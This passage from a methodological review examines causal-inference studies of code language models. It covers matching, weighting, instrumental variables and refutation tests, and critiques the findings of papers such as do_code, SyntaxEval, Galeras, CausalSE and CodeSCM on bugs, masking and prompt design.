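Propensity-score matching pairs each fixed method with a buggy one that has a similar score, and each buggy method with a fixed one. The estimated effect is the average difference in cross-entropy between the paired methods. The example has 80 short fixed methods but only 20 short buggy ones, so the procedure uses each of the 20 several times. The two methods in each pair have the same length and the same cross-entropy, so the estimate is again zero. With many metrics, two methods can have the same score even if one has more loops and the other more variables. Such differences should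 cancel out over many pairs, and a researcher can check this by comparing the metrics of the matched groups.

The propensity score can also serve as a weight. Palacio and colleagues derive this version by rewriting the adjustment formula:

p(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(t, Y, z) / p(t | z)

Each case is weighted by one divided by the probability of the treatment it had. A long method has a 0.8 probability of being buggy, so each of the 80 long buggy methods counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, for a total of 100. Each of the 20 short buggy methods counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, also for a total of 100. The weighted group is half long and half short, and its mean is 2.0, as before. Rare cases are a problem because they get large weights. If only one short method in a hundred were buggy, that method would count a hundred times, and its peculiarities would dominate the result.

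For numerical treatments, such as the number of layers or the edit distance between clones, do_code uses linear regression:

Y = a + b · T + c · Z + error

The coefficient b is the effect of one more unit of treatment when the confounders stay the same. In the example, with Z = 1 for long methods and Z = 0 for short ones, the regression gives Y = 1 + 0 · T + 2 · Z, so length accounts for the whole difference.

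The size of b depends on the unit. Palacio and colleagues report an ATE of −0.0124 on cross-entropy for the number of layers in GPT-2, which they trained with 6, 12 and 24 layers. If this is the effect of a single layer, going from 6 to 24 layers would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.22. Whether that is a small change depends on the 6-layer model's cross-entropy.

A regression also assumes that each extra unit has the same effect, and it needs variation in the data. Palacio and colleagues could not fit one for most of the concept scores because the scores were too similar. Regression was also difficult for Type II clones because the edit distances between them varied little.

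### When is an instrumental variable legitimate?

Matching and regression fail if an important confounder is missing from the data. An instrumental variable can sometimes solve this problem. It must influence the treatment, affect the outcome only through the treatment, and share no unmeasured cause with the outcome.

For example, suppose a company picks half of its projects at random and gives their developers a tool that offers to delete comments. The developers decide whether to accept, and their decision may depend on things nobody has measured, such as how tidy the code is. The random choice of projects does not depend on any of this, so it can serve as an instrument. Suppose developers delete the comments in 60% of files in projects with the tool and in 20% of files elsewhere, and the average cross-entropy is 2.2 with the tool and 2.0 without. The Wald estimator, one of the methods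 DoWhy offers for instruments, divides the difference in the outcome by the difference in the treatment:

(2.2 − 2.0) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5

Deleting comments raises the cross-entropy by 0.5 if the effect is the same for every file. But if the tool that deletes the comments also reformats the code, the reformatting can also affect the cross-entropy, and the calculation is no longer valid.

In the clone experiments, Palacio and colleagues used the number of subwords as an instrument for edit distance. Longer methods leave room for more edits, so length probably does influence edit distance. The second condition, that length affects the outcome only through edit distance, is much harder to defend. In the study of bugs, they treated the same variable as a confounder, which assumes that length affects cross-entropy directly. The clone outcome is a difference between two cross-entropies, so part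 of that effect may cancel out. But if cross-entropy is a sum over tokens, as in their formula, longer methods will also tend to have larger differences.

The choice of estimation method changes the results drastically. For the three models, the back-door estimates on Type II clones were 0.63, 0.87 and 0.56. With subword count as the instrument, they were 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.0017. On Type III clones, the estimate for one model rose from 0.11 to 0.72. Palacio and colleagues conclude that graphs with this instrument were not robust and that researchers need better tools for finding instruments. The instrumental estimates deserve little weight because length probably affects the outcome in ways that bypass the treatment.

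### Trying to refute the estimate

In the last step, the researcher changes the data in a way that should have a known result and estimates the effect again. Three of the four tests in do_code should leave the estimate roughly as it was, and one should reduce it to zero:

- Random common cause: DoWhy generates a random variable that has nothing to do with the data and adds it to the confounders. The estimate should not change.
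- Simulated unobserved common cause: DoWhy generates a variable that correlates with both the treatment and the outcome, to imitate a confounder that the researcher missed. The estimate should change only a little.
- Placebo treatment: DoWhy replaces the real treatment with a random variable. The effect should be zero.
- Random subset: DoWhy repeats the analysis on a random part of the data. The estimate should not change much.

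Sharma and colleagues compare these checks to software tests. The placebo test resembles an integration test because an error at any stage of the analysis can make it fail, though a failure does not show where the error is. The subset test resembles a unit test because it checks only the estimation step.

In a tutorial, Mendez, in *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy*, ran three of the tests on simulated data with a known effect of 1.0. His results show what a clear pass looks like. The other two columns are from the do_code study, for the effects of fixing bugs and removing comments on the cross-entropy of the six-layer GPT-2:

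| | Expected result | Simulated data | Fixing bugs | Removing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect before the tests | | 1.0 (true value) | −0.0002 | 0.0026 |
| Random common cause | Same | 1.005 | −0.0002 | 0.0015 |
| Simulated unobserved common cause | Similar | Not reported | −0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Placebo treatment | Zero | −0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Random subset | Same | 0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.0016 |

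The estimate for comments fails a robustness check. Adding a meaningless variable should have left the estimate unchanged, but it reduced it from 0.0026 to 0.0015. Palacio and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, the causal graph may be wrong, or the treatment may be unsuitable.

They consider the estimate for bugs robust, and it did stay nearly constant. But the placebo had half the effect of the real treatment, so an effect this small is hard to distinguish from noise. The tests support the claim that the estimated effect is close to zero, but not the claim that fixing bugs lowers the cross-entropy by exactly 0.0002.

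The test with a simulated unobserved common cause is the hardest to interpret, because its result depends on how strong the simulated confounder is. According to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package* documentation, the user can set the strength of the confounder's influence on the treatment and on the outcome, or let the library calculate a range. Because a strong enough confounder can overturn almost any estimate and a weak one will hardly change any, the researcher has to argue that the chosen strength is realistic, for instance by comparing it with the influence of a measured confounder such as method length.

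There is also no fixed limit on how far the estimate may move. On Type II clones, the simulated confounder cut the back-door estimates by about half for all three models, from 0.63 to 0.30, from 0.87 to 0.43 and from 0.56 to 0.27. The effects kept their direction but not their size, although Palacio and colleagues call these results stable. Even an estimate that passes all four tests may be wrong, because an unmeasured confounder can be stronger than the simulated one.

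## Do interventions on syntax show that models have learned grammar?

One way to test whether a code model knows grammar is to hide part of a program's syntax tree and see whether the model can restore it. Palacio and colleagues ran such a test in do_code. Because the researchers choose which tokens to hide, the causal effect is easier to establish than it is for bugs, which were in the code before anyone studied it. It is much harder to say what the effect shows about the model's knowledge of grammar.

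### The masking experiment

The experiment needs a masked language model, which fills gaps using the text on both sides. During training, the model learns to restore tokens hidden at random, usually 15% of each sequence.

Palacio and colleagues tested CodeBERT, a masked model with 125 million parameters, on 8,299 Python methods. Velasco, Palacio and colleagues (2024), in *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?*, describe the procedure more fully under the name SyntaxEval and add a smaller model, CodeBERTa, with 84 million parameters. It has four steps:

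1. Choose an AST node type, such as `for_statement`, and find its tokens in a snippet.
2. Hide those tokens in one copy of the snippet. In a control copy, hide the same number of tokens at random positions.
3. Let the model fill the gaps in both copies.
4. Parse the results and compare the nodes in each tree with those in the original.

Here is a short function with ten of its 21 tokens hidden in each copy, counting each word or symbol as one token and ignoring whitespace:

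```
Original               Loop hidden            Random tokens hidden

def total(items):      def total(items):      def ?(items?:
    s = 0                  s = 0                  ? = ?
    for k in items:        ? ? ? ? ?              for ? in ??
        s = s + k          ? ? ? ? ?                  s ? s ? k
    return s               return s               ? s
```

A single random mask might happen to be easy or hard, so Velasco and colleagues made 20 randomly masked versions of each snippet and averaged their scores. They then adjusted for seven possible confounders: parsing errors, tree height, cyclomatic complexity, and the numbers of nodes, whitespaces, lines and tokens. This adjustment should make little difference, because every snippet gets both kinds of mask regardless of its length or complexity.

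The table gives their estimated effects on the Jaccard index, which is 1 when the restored program has the same node types as the original:

| Hidden node type | CodeBERTa | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| `for_statement` | −0.269 | −0.101 |
| `while_statement` | −0.200 | −0.096 |
| `comparison_operator` | −0.186 | −0.027 |
| `if_statement` | −0.163 | −0.118 |
| `string` | −0.156 | −0.168 |
| `return_statement` | −0.144 | −0.121 |
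| `parameters` | −0.140 | −0.048 |
| `boolean_operator` | −0.083 | −0.150 |
| `if_clause` | −0.070 | −0.040 |
| `for_in_clause` | −0.059 | −0.053 |
| `identifier` | 0.016 | −0.075 |

The do_code results for CodeBERT are almost identical, with effects of −0.168 for strings, −0.151 for boolean operators and −0.027 for comparison operators. The eleven Jaccard effects each differ by at most about 0.003 between the two papers. The papers appear to report the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence about CodeBERT.

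### Which kind of masking does more harm?

In the do_code paper's results, masking random tokens harms code predictions less than masking grammar-based categories does. Most readers would conclude the reverse from the paper's summary, which says that masking random tokens "has more impact on code predictions than masking grammar-based categories".

Velasco and colleagues define the treatment and control explicitly. Y₁ is the similarity after hiding a syntax node, Y₀ is the similarity after hiding random tokens, and the effect is:

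τ = E[Y₁ − Y₀]

A negative effect therefore means that the model restored the program less accurately when a syntax node was missing. This is consistent with the mean Jaccard index, which was lower after node masking than after random masking for both CodeBERT (0.76 versus 0.84) and CodeBERTa (0.78 versus 0.88). The confusion seems to come from the word "impact". Velasco and colleagues also write that random tokens have "more influence" on performance, and explain that the model predicts those tokens accurately.

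One of do_code's robustness checks, the random-subset test R4, has a similar problem. For the masking experiment, the paper reports R4 values near zero, such as −0.004 for strings, and treats them as confirmation. If these are subset results, the effect disappeared and the test failed. They are more likely placebo results, which should be near zero and which Velasco and colleagues say they computed. The R4 column also contains a value of 5.91, which is impossible for a difference between two scores that range from 0 to 1.

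Palacio and colleagues also argue that the correlations support the effects and show no confounding. For `for_in_clause`, the correlation is −0.42 and the effect is −0.05. But these numbers are on different scales, since a correlation depends on the spread of the scores and an effect is a difference in scores. The better argument against confounding is that every snippet received both kinds of mask.

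Velasco and colleagues report negative effects but also say that they found no evidence of effects from syntactic features, which is inconsistent. They call the overall gap between the two kinds of masking insignificant because the middle halves of the two distributions overlap. That overlap shows that snippets vary a lot, but the averages can still differ. With 8,000 snippets and a standard deviation of about 0.2, the standard error of an average is about 0.002, so a gap of 0.08 or 0.10 is very unlikely to be chance.

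They take the negative effects as a sign that the models have not learned syntax, arguing that a model that had would restore syntax nodes better than random tokens. This doesn't follow. In the example above, a model could replace the hidden loop with `s = s + len(items) + 1`, which also has ten tokens. The result is valid Python, but it has no loop, so its tree differs from the original's. A model with perfect knowledge of Python's grammar could make this choice, because grammar determines which programs are valid, not which one the developer wrote. Counting how often the restored program parses would be a more direct test.

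Comparing the two models also shows why the gap is a poor measure of grammatical knowledge. CodeBERTa restores programs more accurately than CodeBERT on average under both kinds of masking, but its gap is larger for eight of the eleven types, partly because it does so well on random tokens. The gap alone would suggest that CodeBERT knows more grammar.

### Is random masking a fair control?

Random masking controls for the number of hidden tokens, but it leaves much more of the local context in place. Hiding the loop in the example leaves only the first and last of the ten missing tokens with a visible neighbour. In the random copy, all ten have one, though the average would be about eight if ten of the 21 tokens were chosen at random. A model can often fill in `s ? s + k` from the surrounding symbols without having learned anything about loops.

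*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) tests two larger generative models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by hiding one use of a variable, such as the `b` in `return a + b`. The paper uses the AST to choose the variable instead of masking tokens at random, because a model may be able to guess a randomly chosen token from short, common sequences of neighbouring tokens.

The length of the gap could explain much of the pattern in SyntaxEval. Loops and if-statements include their bodies, so hiding them leaves long gaps, and hiding them has some of the largest negative effects. The conditions and loop clauses inside comprehensions are usually short, and their effects are smaller. Velasco and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with some nodes because those nodes contain other types of node. This may be so, but such nodes are also longer, and the experiment does not separate length from grammatical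 complexity.

Identifiers are a useful comparison because they are short and scattered through the program, so hiding them is more like random masking. The scoring also makes them easier to predict, since any valid name in the right place produces an `identifier` node. Replacing `items` with `values` does not lower the score, even if it breaks the program. CodeBERTa's effect for identifiers was close to zero, as one would expect. CodeBERT's was −0.075, perhaps because hiding every name at once also hides each name's other occurrences.

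The scores also include code that the model never had to restore. Suppose a method has 12 distinct node types, and the model fails to restore its only boolean operator but adds no new types. The Jaccard index is then 11/12, or 0.92. Velasco and colleagues call scores above 0.5 acceptable, but a model could reach that level while failing on every hidden node. To interpret the scores, researchers would need to know how a very simple method would score, such as filling every gap with the most common token.

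The size of the effect also depends on the similarity measure. For `while_statement`, CodeBERT's effect is −0.096 on the Jaccard index but only −0.009 on the normalised Levenshtein measure, which accounts for node order. Someone who used only the second measure would conclude that hiding while-loops does hardly any more harm than hiding random tokens.

A better control would hide a continuous stretch of code that is as long as the hidden node but crosses node boundaries in the syntax tree, so that both gaps remove the same amount of local context. In `for k in items: s = s + k`, for example, it might hide `in items: s =`. If the model restored complete nodes better than these stretches, that would be evidence that it uses the structure of the tree.

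Even with this control, masked models may do better on random gaps because they were trained on them, an explanation that Velasco and colleagues suggest themselves. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) offers some support for it. The paper trained models of about one billion parameters to fill gaps in code, using either single AST nodes or spans aligned with the tree. The models trained on single nodes did better on tasks where the missing piece was usually a single node. On the other tasks, the differences were not statistically significant. Both kinds of training used the syntax tree, so the advantage seems to come from training on the same kind of gap as in the test.

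*TreeDiff* (2025) also compares training with random masks and training with masks based on the AST. One task asked for a program that checks whether two strings contain the same characters, regardless of how often each appears. The model trained on random masks wrote a program that compares the sorted strings, which wrongly treats `aab` and `ab` as different. The model trained on AST masks followed the instructions more closely. Such examples suggest that the choice of masks can affect more than syntax, but they were selected as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of a general difference.

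### Tests on larger generative models

SyntaxEval tested two small masked models, and its results may not apply to the much larger models that now generate code from left to right. The closest recent studies of larger models use different interventions, so they do not directly confirm or contradict SyntaxEval's results.

*AnCoder* (2026) avoids one of the main problems with SyntaxEval by having the model predict the same token in each condition, so the comparison does not depend on whether some tokens are inherently easier than others. It uses a diffusion model with 809 million parameters, which generates code by gradually filling in masked tokens. The test hides a token together with tokens from the constructs that contain it, such as `return`, `if`, `while` and `def`. It then reveals either some of these enclosing tokens or some random tokens from elsewhere, and measures how much each helps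 the model predict the original token.

Distance could still matter, since an enclosing `return` is often right next to the hidden token. *AnCoder* reveals the nearest constructs first in one condition and the furthest first in another. If a distant `def` helps more than a random token at a similar distance, the model is probably using the structure of the program. A comparison with random tokens at any distance would be weaker evidence.

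*TokDrift* (2025) changes how the tokenizer splits a program and checks whether the model's output still does the same thing. This is relevant to grammar because tokens often do not match the units of the syntax tree. The paper tested nine code models on bug fixing, summarisation and translation. Mismatches between the tokenizer and the grammar affected all nine, including the larger ones. This suggests that the models do not fully abstract away from how their input is split. They may still have learned the grammar but be sensitive to unfamiliar tokens.

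*Exploring Code Analysis* (2023) tested models on syntax more directly by asking them to write out the AST of a program. The strongest models rarely failed, and their mistakes were mostly small omissions, such as leaving out `System` in `System.out.print(a)`. Weaker models dropped whole statements or blocks. Accuracy generally increased with size, so it is risky to generalise from an 84-million-parameter model to larger ones. But a model that can write out an AST does not necessarily use the same information when it completes code, so this test cannot replace an intervention.

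### Do concept scores cause the model's loss?

In the masking experiment, the treatment is a change to the code. In the ASTxplainer paper, Palacio and colleagues instead used the model's own scores for programming concepts as the treatment. They asked how much a higher score for identifiers or loops would lower the cross-entropy of a snippet.

They studied the weakest and strongest of their twelve models, GPT-Neo 125M and the Python version of CodeGen. They used linear regression to adjust for cyclomatic complexity, tree height, number of nodes and sequence length. The effects are slopes, so −1.78 means a 0.1 increase in the concept score goes with a 0.178 decrease in cross-entropy.

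| Concept used as treatment | GPT-Neo 125M | CodeGen 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all concepts | −1.60 | −1.78 |
| `identifier` | −1.78 | −2.89 |
| `string` | −0.36 | −0.55 |
| `if_statement` | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| `for_statement` | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| `comparison_operator` | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| `lambda` | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The average effect for CodeGen is 1.78 in the paper's text but -1.78 in its table. The negative value is more plausible, since better predictions should go with a lower loss.

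Palacio and colleagues conclude that syntax concepts influence cross-entropy even after adjusting for features of the code. In the later ASTrust paper, they again claim a causal connection between learning error and the prediction of syntax categories. But the concept scores and the cross-entropy come from the same token probabilities, so part of the relationship follows from how they are calculated.

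Suppose a snippet has ten tokens. The model gives three identifiers a probability of 0.25 each and the other seven tokens a probability of 0.5 each. The cross-entropy is:

(3 × 2 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 1.3 bits

If the probability of each identifier rises to 0.5, the cross-entropy falls to 1 bit. The identifier score rises by 0.25 and the loss falls by 0.3, so the slope is −1.2. Any ten tokens with these probabilities would give the same slope, whether or not they were code.

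The slope also depends on how common the concept is. If the probability of only one token, perhaps a loop keyword, rises from 0.25 to 0.5 while the other nine stay at 0.5, the cross-entropy falls from 1.1 to 1 bit, and the slope is only −0.4. Identifiers are among the most common elements in code, so it is not surprising that they have the largest effect in the table. Their large effect doesn't mean that predicting names well helps the model predict everything else.

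The causal graph has the same problem. It has an arrow from the concept score to the cross-entropy, but a researcher cannot set the score directly. Raising it would require changing the code or the model, which would change the token probabilities, and these completely determine both the score and the cross-entropy. The token probabilities are therefore a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Adjusting for code length or complexity does not remove this common cause, and adjusting for the probabilities would leave no effect to estimate.

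Some of the scores may also measure something other than prediction quality. The score for if-statements has a correlation of 0.58 with cyclomatic complexity in both models, although one model is much better than the other. Palacio and colleagues attribute this to complexity counting branches, but a measure of how well a model predicts if-statements would not normally rise with the number of branches. One possible explanation is that snippets without an if-statement received a score of zero. The score would then depend partly on whether a snippet contains one, which is the same for every model. The correlations for other concepts, such as `for_statement` and `lambda`, are also nearly identical across the two models.

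Palacio and colleagues attribute GPT-Neo's positive effect of 0.20 for `lambda` to the model's lack of training on code with lambda expressions. However, the effect is also positive for CodeGen, which was trained on Python. If the score mainly reflects whether a lambda is present, the positive effects may only mean that snippets with lambdas are harder to predict.

The regression can still usefully describe where the loss is concentrated. If a model's cross-entropy varies mostly with its scores for identifiers, a developer who wants to reduce the loss might look at identifiers first. To find out whether poor prediction of identifiers causes other errors, researchers would have to change the identifiers in the input and measure the loss only on the other tokens, so that the treatment and the outcome no longer share the same probabilities.

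## What do interventions on prompts and generation settings show?

The treatments discussed so far have been properties of existing code or of the network itself. Developers mostly use code models to generate code from a written instruction, perhaps with an unfinished function and a few examples, so researchers can also use this request as the treatment. They give a model the same programming task with two different prompts, or change a generation setting such as how randomly the model picks each token, and compare the results.

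Most of these studies also measure a different outcome. They judge the finished code by its similarity to a reference solution or by whether it passes tests, which also works for commercial models that researchers can only query.

Confounding should matter much less here than it did for bugs. As in the masking experiment, researchers can give every task every treatment, so the tasks themselves can't explain a difference between the groups. The main difficulty is that a new prompt usually changes several things at once.

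### Does a more detailed prompt help ChatGPT?

In *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues (2023) built Galeras, a benchmark for such comparisons. They collected about 227,000 Python methods from popular GitHub repositories, using only commits from 2022, which they assumed were too recent for ChatGPT's training data. About 57,000 of the methods have a usable docstring, a description in plain language. They also drew five testbeds of about 3,000 methods each: three for completing code, one for writing commit messages and one for summarising code. Each method comes with measurements, such as its number of lines and tokens, that researchers can treat as potential confounders.

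To demonstrate the benchmark, they asked ChatGPT to complete methods from a testbed with docstrings, and compared three prompts:

- The control prompt asks for the completion of a partial method.
- The instruction prompt also asks ChatGPT to return only code.
- The docstring prompt uses two messages. It supplies the function's name, partial code and docstring, and asks ChatGPT to remove comments and optimise the code.

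The main outcome was the Levenshtein similarity between the generated code and the developer's version, where higher is better.

| | Control | Instruction prompt | Docstring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.469 |
| BLEU | 0.444 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Effect on similarity, by stratification or weighting | | −5.1 points | +3.3 points |
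| Effect on similarity, by matching | | −3.7 points | +6.9 points |

Stratification groups cases with similar propensity scores and averages the differences within the groups. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues report the 3.3 points as an average treatment effect of about 3%, and conclude that the docstring prompt did better purely because of the information it contains. The experiment can't establish this, because the docstring prompt also splits the request in two and asks for shorter, optimised code, and any of these changes could have raised the similarity. The direction of the effect also depends on the measure, since the docstring prompt did worst by BLEU and the instruction prompt did best.

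The Galeras study also reports a correlation of about 0.41 between prompt size and accuracy for the instruction prompt, and correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for the other two. These correlations do not show that longer instructions help, because the wording of the request stays the same within each type of prompt, so a longer prompt mainly means that ChatGPT received more code. Across types of prompt, the treatment itself affects size, since adding a docstring makes a prompt longer. Treating size as a confounder, as the study does, therefore risks removing part of the treatment's effect.

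### Why did CausalSE reach a different conclusion?

In 2026, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues ran a very similar comparison to demonstrate their framework, CausalSE. It extends do_code with a preliminary stage for choosing variables, more checks on the causal graph, and a final comparison of raw and adjusted results. They used about 2,900 Galeras methods, three prompts much like the earlier ones, and a model they identify as GPT-3. The outcome was a normalised Levenshtein distance, so a positive effect means worse code.

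| Effect on distance, compared with control | Instruction prompt | Docstring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.0090 | −0.0083 |
| Matching | 0.0042 (p = 0.42) | −0.0098 (p = 0.29) |
| Stratification | 0.0090 (p = 0.001) | −0.0083 (p = 0.001) |
| Weighting | 0.0090 (p = 0.001) | −0.0083 (p = 0.001) |
| Instrumental variable | 0.14 (p = 0.001) | 0.14 (p = 0.001) |

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the prompts had no significant causal effect and that confounders such as code length produced the apparent improvement, but their estimates contradict this. If code length had produced the difference, adjusting for it would have made the difference smaller, but stratification and weighting give exactly the raw difference.

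This is expected, because the dataset contains each method once under each prompt. When two prompts are compared, every method therefore has a propensity score of 0.5, whatever its length or complexity. All cases get the same weight, so the adjustment has nothing to correct.

The same fact probably explains why matching disagrees. If all the scores are 0.5, every match is equally good, so the algorithm has to choose arbitrarily. One refutation test supports this explanation. Adding a meaningless random variable, which would break the ties, moved the matching estimates to 0.0090 and −0.0082, almost exactly the raw differences. The matching estimates in the Galeras study moved in the same way, from −3.7 to −5.2 points and from 6.9 to 3.3. The high p-values from matching are therefore poor evidence that the prompts had no effect. A simpler analysis would compare each method's result under one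 prompt with its result under the other.

The instrumental-variable estimates are implausible. They put the increase in distance at 0.14 for both prompts, almost three times the control's average distance of 0.048, even though one prompt raised the distance and the other lowered it. The instruments were the number of words in the prompt and the size of its vocabulary. An instrument has to influence the treatment, but here the treatment is the choice of prompt, which influences both instruments. Both also depend on the partial code, which can affect the outcome directly. The estimate for the instruction prompt nevertheless passed both refutation tests.

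The two studies may describe the same experiment. Their test methods have nearly identical average lengths and complexities. In the Galeras study, the instruction prompt increased the number of edits by 111 and the docstring prompt reduced it by 102, and dividing both numbers by about 12,300 gives the effects in the CausalSE study. The CodeBLEU scores differ, so this is uncertain. If the experiment is the same, the papers differ only in how they interpret the estimates. Both studies found matching less stable than stratification and weighting, and these two methods gave effects in the same directions in both studies. The Galeras paper treats the effects as real, while the CausalSE paper calls them slight. On the CausalSE scale, the docstring prompt's effect is −0.0083, which is a 17% reduction from the control's average distance.

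With the docstring prompt, the model was asked only for code, so the distance may have fallen partly because it left out explanations. That would be little evidence that the code itself was better. In the CausalSE study, the model wrote an average of 85 words with the control prompt, 113 with the instruction prompt and 60 with the docstring prompt, which was also the average for the developers' methods.

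The description of the instruction prompt is also doubtful. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues say that it contains only the function's signature, while the control contains partial code. But the average, minimum and maximum word counts are all 14 higher for the instruction prompts than for the control prompts, so the treatment seems to add 14 words of instruction to the same code.

### Which part of the prompt matters?

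*CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) avoids some of these problems by changing one component of the prompt at a time. The components are the natural-language description of the task, the structure of the code, the function name, and examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The function name is separate because it is part of the code but also describes in words what the function should do.

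Gupta and colleagues' causal graph contains two latent mediators, variables that can't be observed directly, for the meaning of the prompt's code and the meaning of its natural language. The code structure and the examples act through the meaning of the code, the description acts through the meaning of the natural language, and the function name acts through both. Each component may also affect the output independently of meaning, for instance because the model learned to associate a certain layout with a certain answer. Gupta and colleagues regard such effects as spurious.

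They measure two effects. The total effect of a component is the accuracy lost when they remove it. The direct effect is the part that bypasses meaning. In mediation analysis, researchers isolate a direct effect by changing the treatment while holding the mediator at its original value:

direct effect = E[Y(x, M(x))] − E[Y(x′, M(x))]

Here x is the original component, x′ is the changed one and M(x) is the meaning of the original. With the terms in this order, a loss of accuracy gives a positive value. Nobody can hold a latent meaning fixed inside a model, so Gupta and colleagues chose edits that should not alter it. If M(x′) = M(x), the direct effect is the accuracy lost after the edit.

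| Component | Edit for the total effect | Edit for the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Delete it | Put `DOCSTRING:` in front of it |
| Code structure | Delete the code and describe the function header in words | Add code that has no effect on the result |
| Function name | Replace it with a standard name | Add the prefix `func_` |
| Examples | Delete them | Replace each equality with two inequalities |

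Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, WizardCoder-15B and Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+ (164 Python problems), on mMBPP+ (399 Python problems) and on small Python and Java subsets of CoderEval. The outcome was the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The table gives the results for HumanEval+, with the loss in percentage points after each kind of edit (total effect / direct effect):

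| | GPT-4 Turbo | WizardCoder-15B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full prompt | 81.7% | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| Description | 42.1 / 1.2 | 30.5 / 5.5 | 33.5 / 3.7 |
| Code structure | 1.8 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 9.8 | 0.6 / 3.7 |
| Function name | 18.9 / 1.8 | 6.1 / 2.4 | 11.0 / 3.1 |
| Examples | 5.5 / 2.4 | 12.2 / 12.2 | 6.1 / 4.3 |

The description matters most on this benchmark. Many of the direct effects are small, since one problem is worth 0.6 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost only two to four problems after each edit. WizardCoder is an exception, because it lost as much accuracy when the examples contained inequalities as when it had no examples.

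Gupta and colleagues list the absence of confounders as an assumption and a limitation, but it is reasonable here because they edited the prompts themselves and tested the same problems each time. The direct effects depend on a much stronger assumption, that the edits preserve meaning. In Python, replacing `f(x) == y` with `f(x) <= y` and `f(x) >= y` preserves meaning if the function returns a number. If it returns a dictionary or `None`, the new comparisons raise an error, so the examples no longer describe a working function.

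The size of the direct effect depends on which edit is used, even when the meaning stays the same. In a second experiment with WizardCoder on mMBPP+, rewriting the examples with a double negative instead of inequalities raised the direct effect from 0.75 to 3.23 points. It is safer to read these numbers as the model's sensitivity to particular edits than as a measure of every effect that bypasses meaning.

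Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect also doesn't show how much of the effect goes through meaning, because the two come from different edits. For WizardCoder, adding useless code did more harm (9.8 points) than deleting the code structure (4.3 points).

Function names had their largest effect on mMBPP+, where GPT-4 Turbo lost 42.9 points when a standard name replaced the original. The other two models lost only 4.0 and 6.0 points. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 19.1 points when the description was missing, but this difference does not establish that it relies more on the name than on the description. With the name replaced, the share of runtime errors among its failures rose by 32 points and the share of wrong answers fell by 31, which could also happen if the model often wrote a correct function under a different name from the one the tests called.

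Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had memorised the original names. It used them in 11.5% of HumanEval+ problems and 7.2% of mMBPP+ problems even though the prompt contained a standard name. Llama-3 did so in 10.3% of HumanEval+ problems. GPT-4 Turbo also solved about 40% of HumanEval+ without the descriptions. Gupta and colleagues suspect memorisation, although the function names and examples often reveal what a program should do.

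The Java results show how an edit can help for reasons unrelated to understanding. With useless code added, GPT-4 Turbo solved ten more of the 55 problems, an increase of 18.2 percentage points. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the extra code stopped the model from inventing a class that the program did not need. Llama-3 invented a class in all 55 problems and solved none of them.

### Does the wording matter?

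Developers can also describe the same task in different words. *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite Python problems from APPS, a benchmark with tests and reference solutions, with twelve options for the rewriting. Six were to make the text longer, shorter, more formal, more fluent, more technical or more logical. The other six gave the model a role, such as a student, or a scenario, such as improving someone else's unclear question.

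They then gave the problems to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo fine-tuned on APPS. For each model, they used an algorithm to learn a causal graph from 6,000 data points, whereas do_code requires drawing the graph by hand. They specified in advance only that the rewriting option affects the wording and the wording affects the code. They measured 255 linguistic features of the wording, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The outcomes included test results, similarity to the reference solution and violations of Python's style guide.

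For the two larger models, longer and more formal wording generally made the code less similar to the reference solution, while shorter and more fluent wording made it more similar. Ji and colleagues advise developers to remove redundant information and keep prompts simple. In their pilot study, however, longer rewrites raised the share of passed tests by 0.95 percentage points and formal ones by 0.61, while shorter ones lowered it by 0.29. These changes are small, but they go in the opposite direction. Code can be correct without resembling the reference, so the advice is less certain for developers who care about correctness.

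The roles and scenarios seemed to help. Among the three outcomes that each option affected most, Ji and colleagues found improvements in 13 of 18 cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 15 of 18 for GPT-4. They conclude that role-playing is an effective way to improve code generation. But they gave the roles to the model that rewrote the problem, not to the one that wrote the code, so the result doesn't show that telling a code model to act as an expert programmer improves its code.

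As a check, the learned graphs were used to predict the outcomes, and they explained more than 80% of the variance in most cases. But good predictions do not show that the arrows in a graph are right. In an example from the paper, a problem's difficulty affects both the quality of the prompt and the quality of the code. A formula that uses only difficulty predicts the code's quality perfectly, but wrongly implies that the prompt has no effect.

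Some features that the graphs identify are also hard to interpret. For GPT-4, one of the most frequent is the number of references to money per sentence. Ji and colleagues take such features as a sign of how complex the information is. But they instruct the rewriting model to keep mathematical symbols in LaTeX, which often puts formulas between dollar signs, so the software that counts references to money may have been counting formulas.

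A direct test of the graphs gives better evidence that they are useful. Ji and colleagues searched them for combinations of rewriting options that should raise the BLEU similarity to the reference, and then generated code with the new prompts:

| | Original BLEU | Best single option | Combination chosen with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.707 | −0.137 | −0.097 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.501 | +0.024 | +0.053 |
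| GPT-4 | 0.487 | +0.045 | +0.075 |

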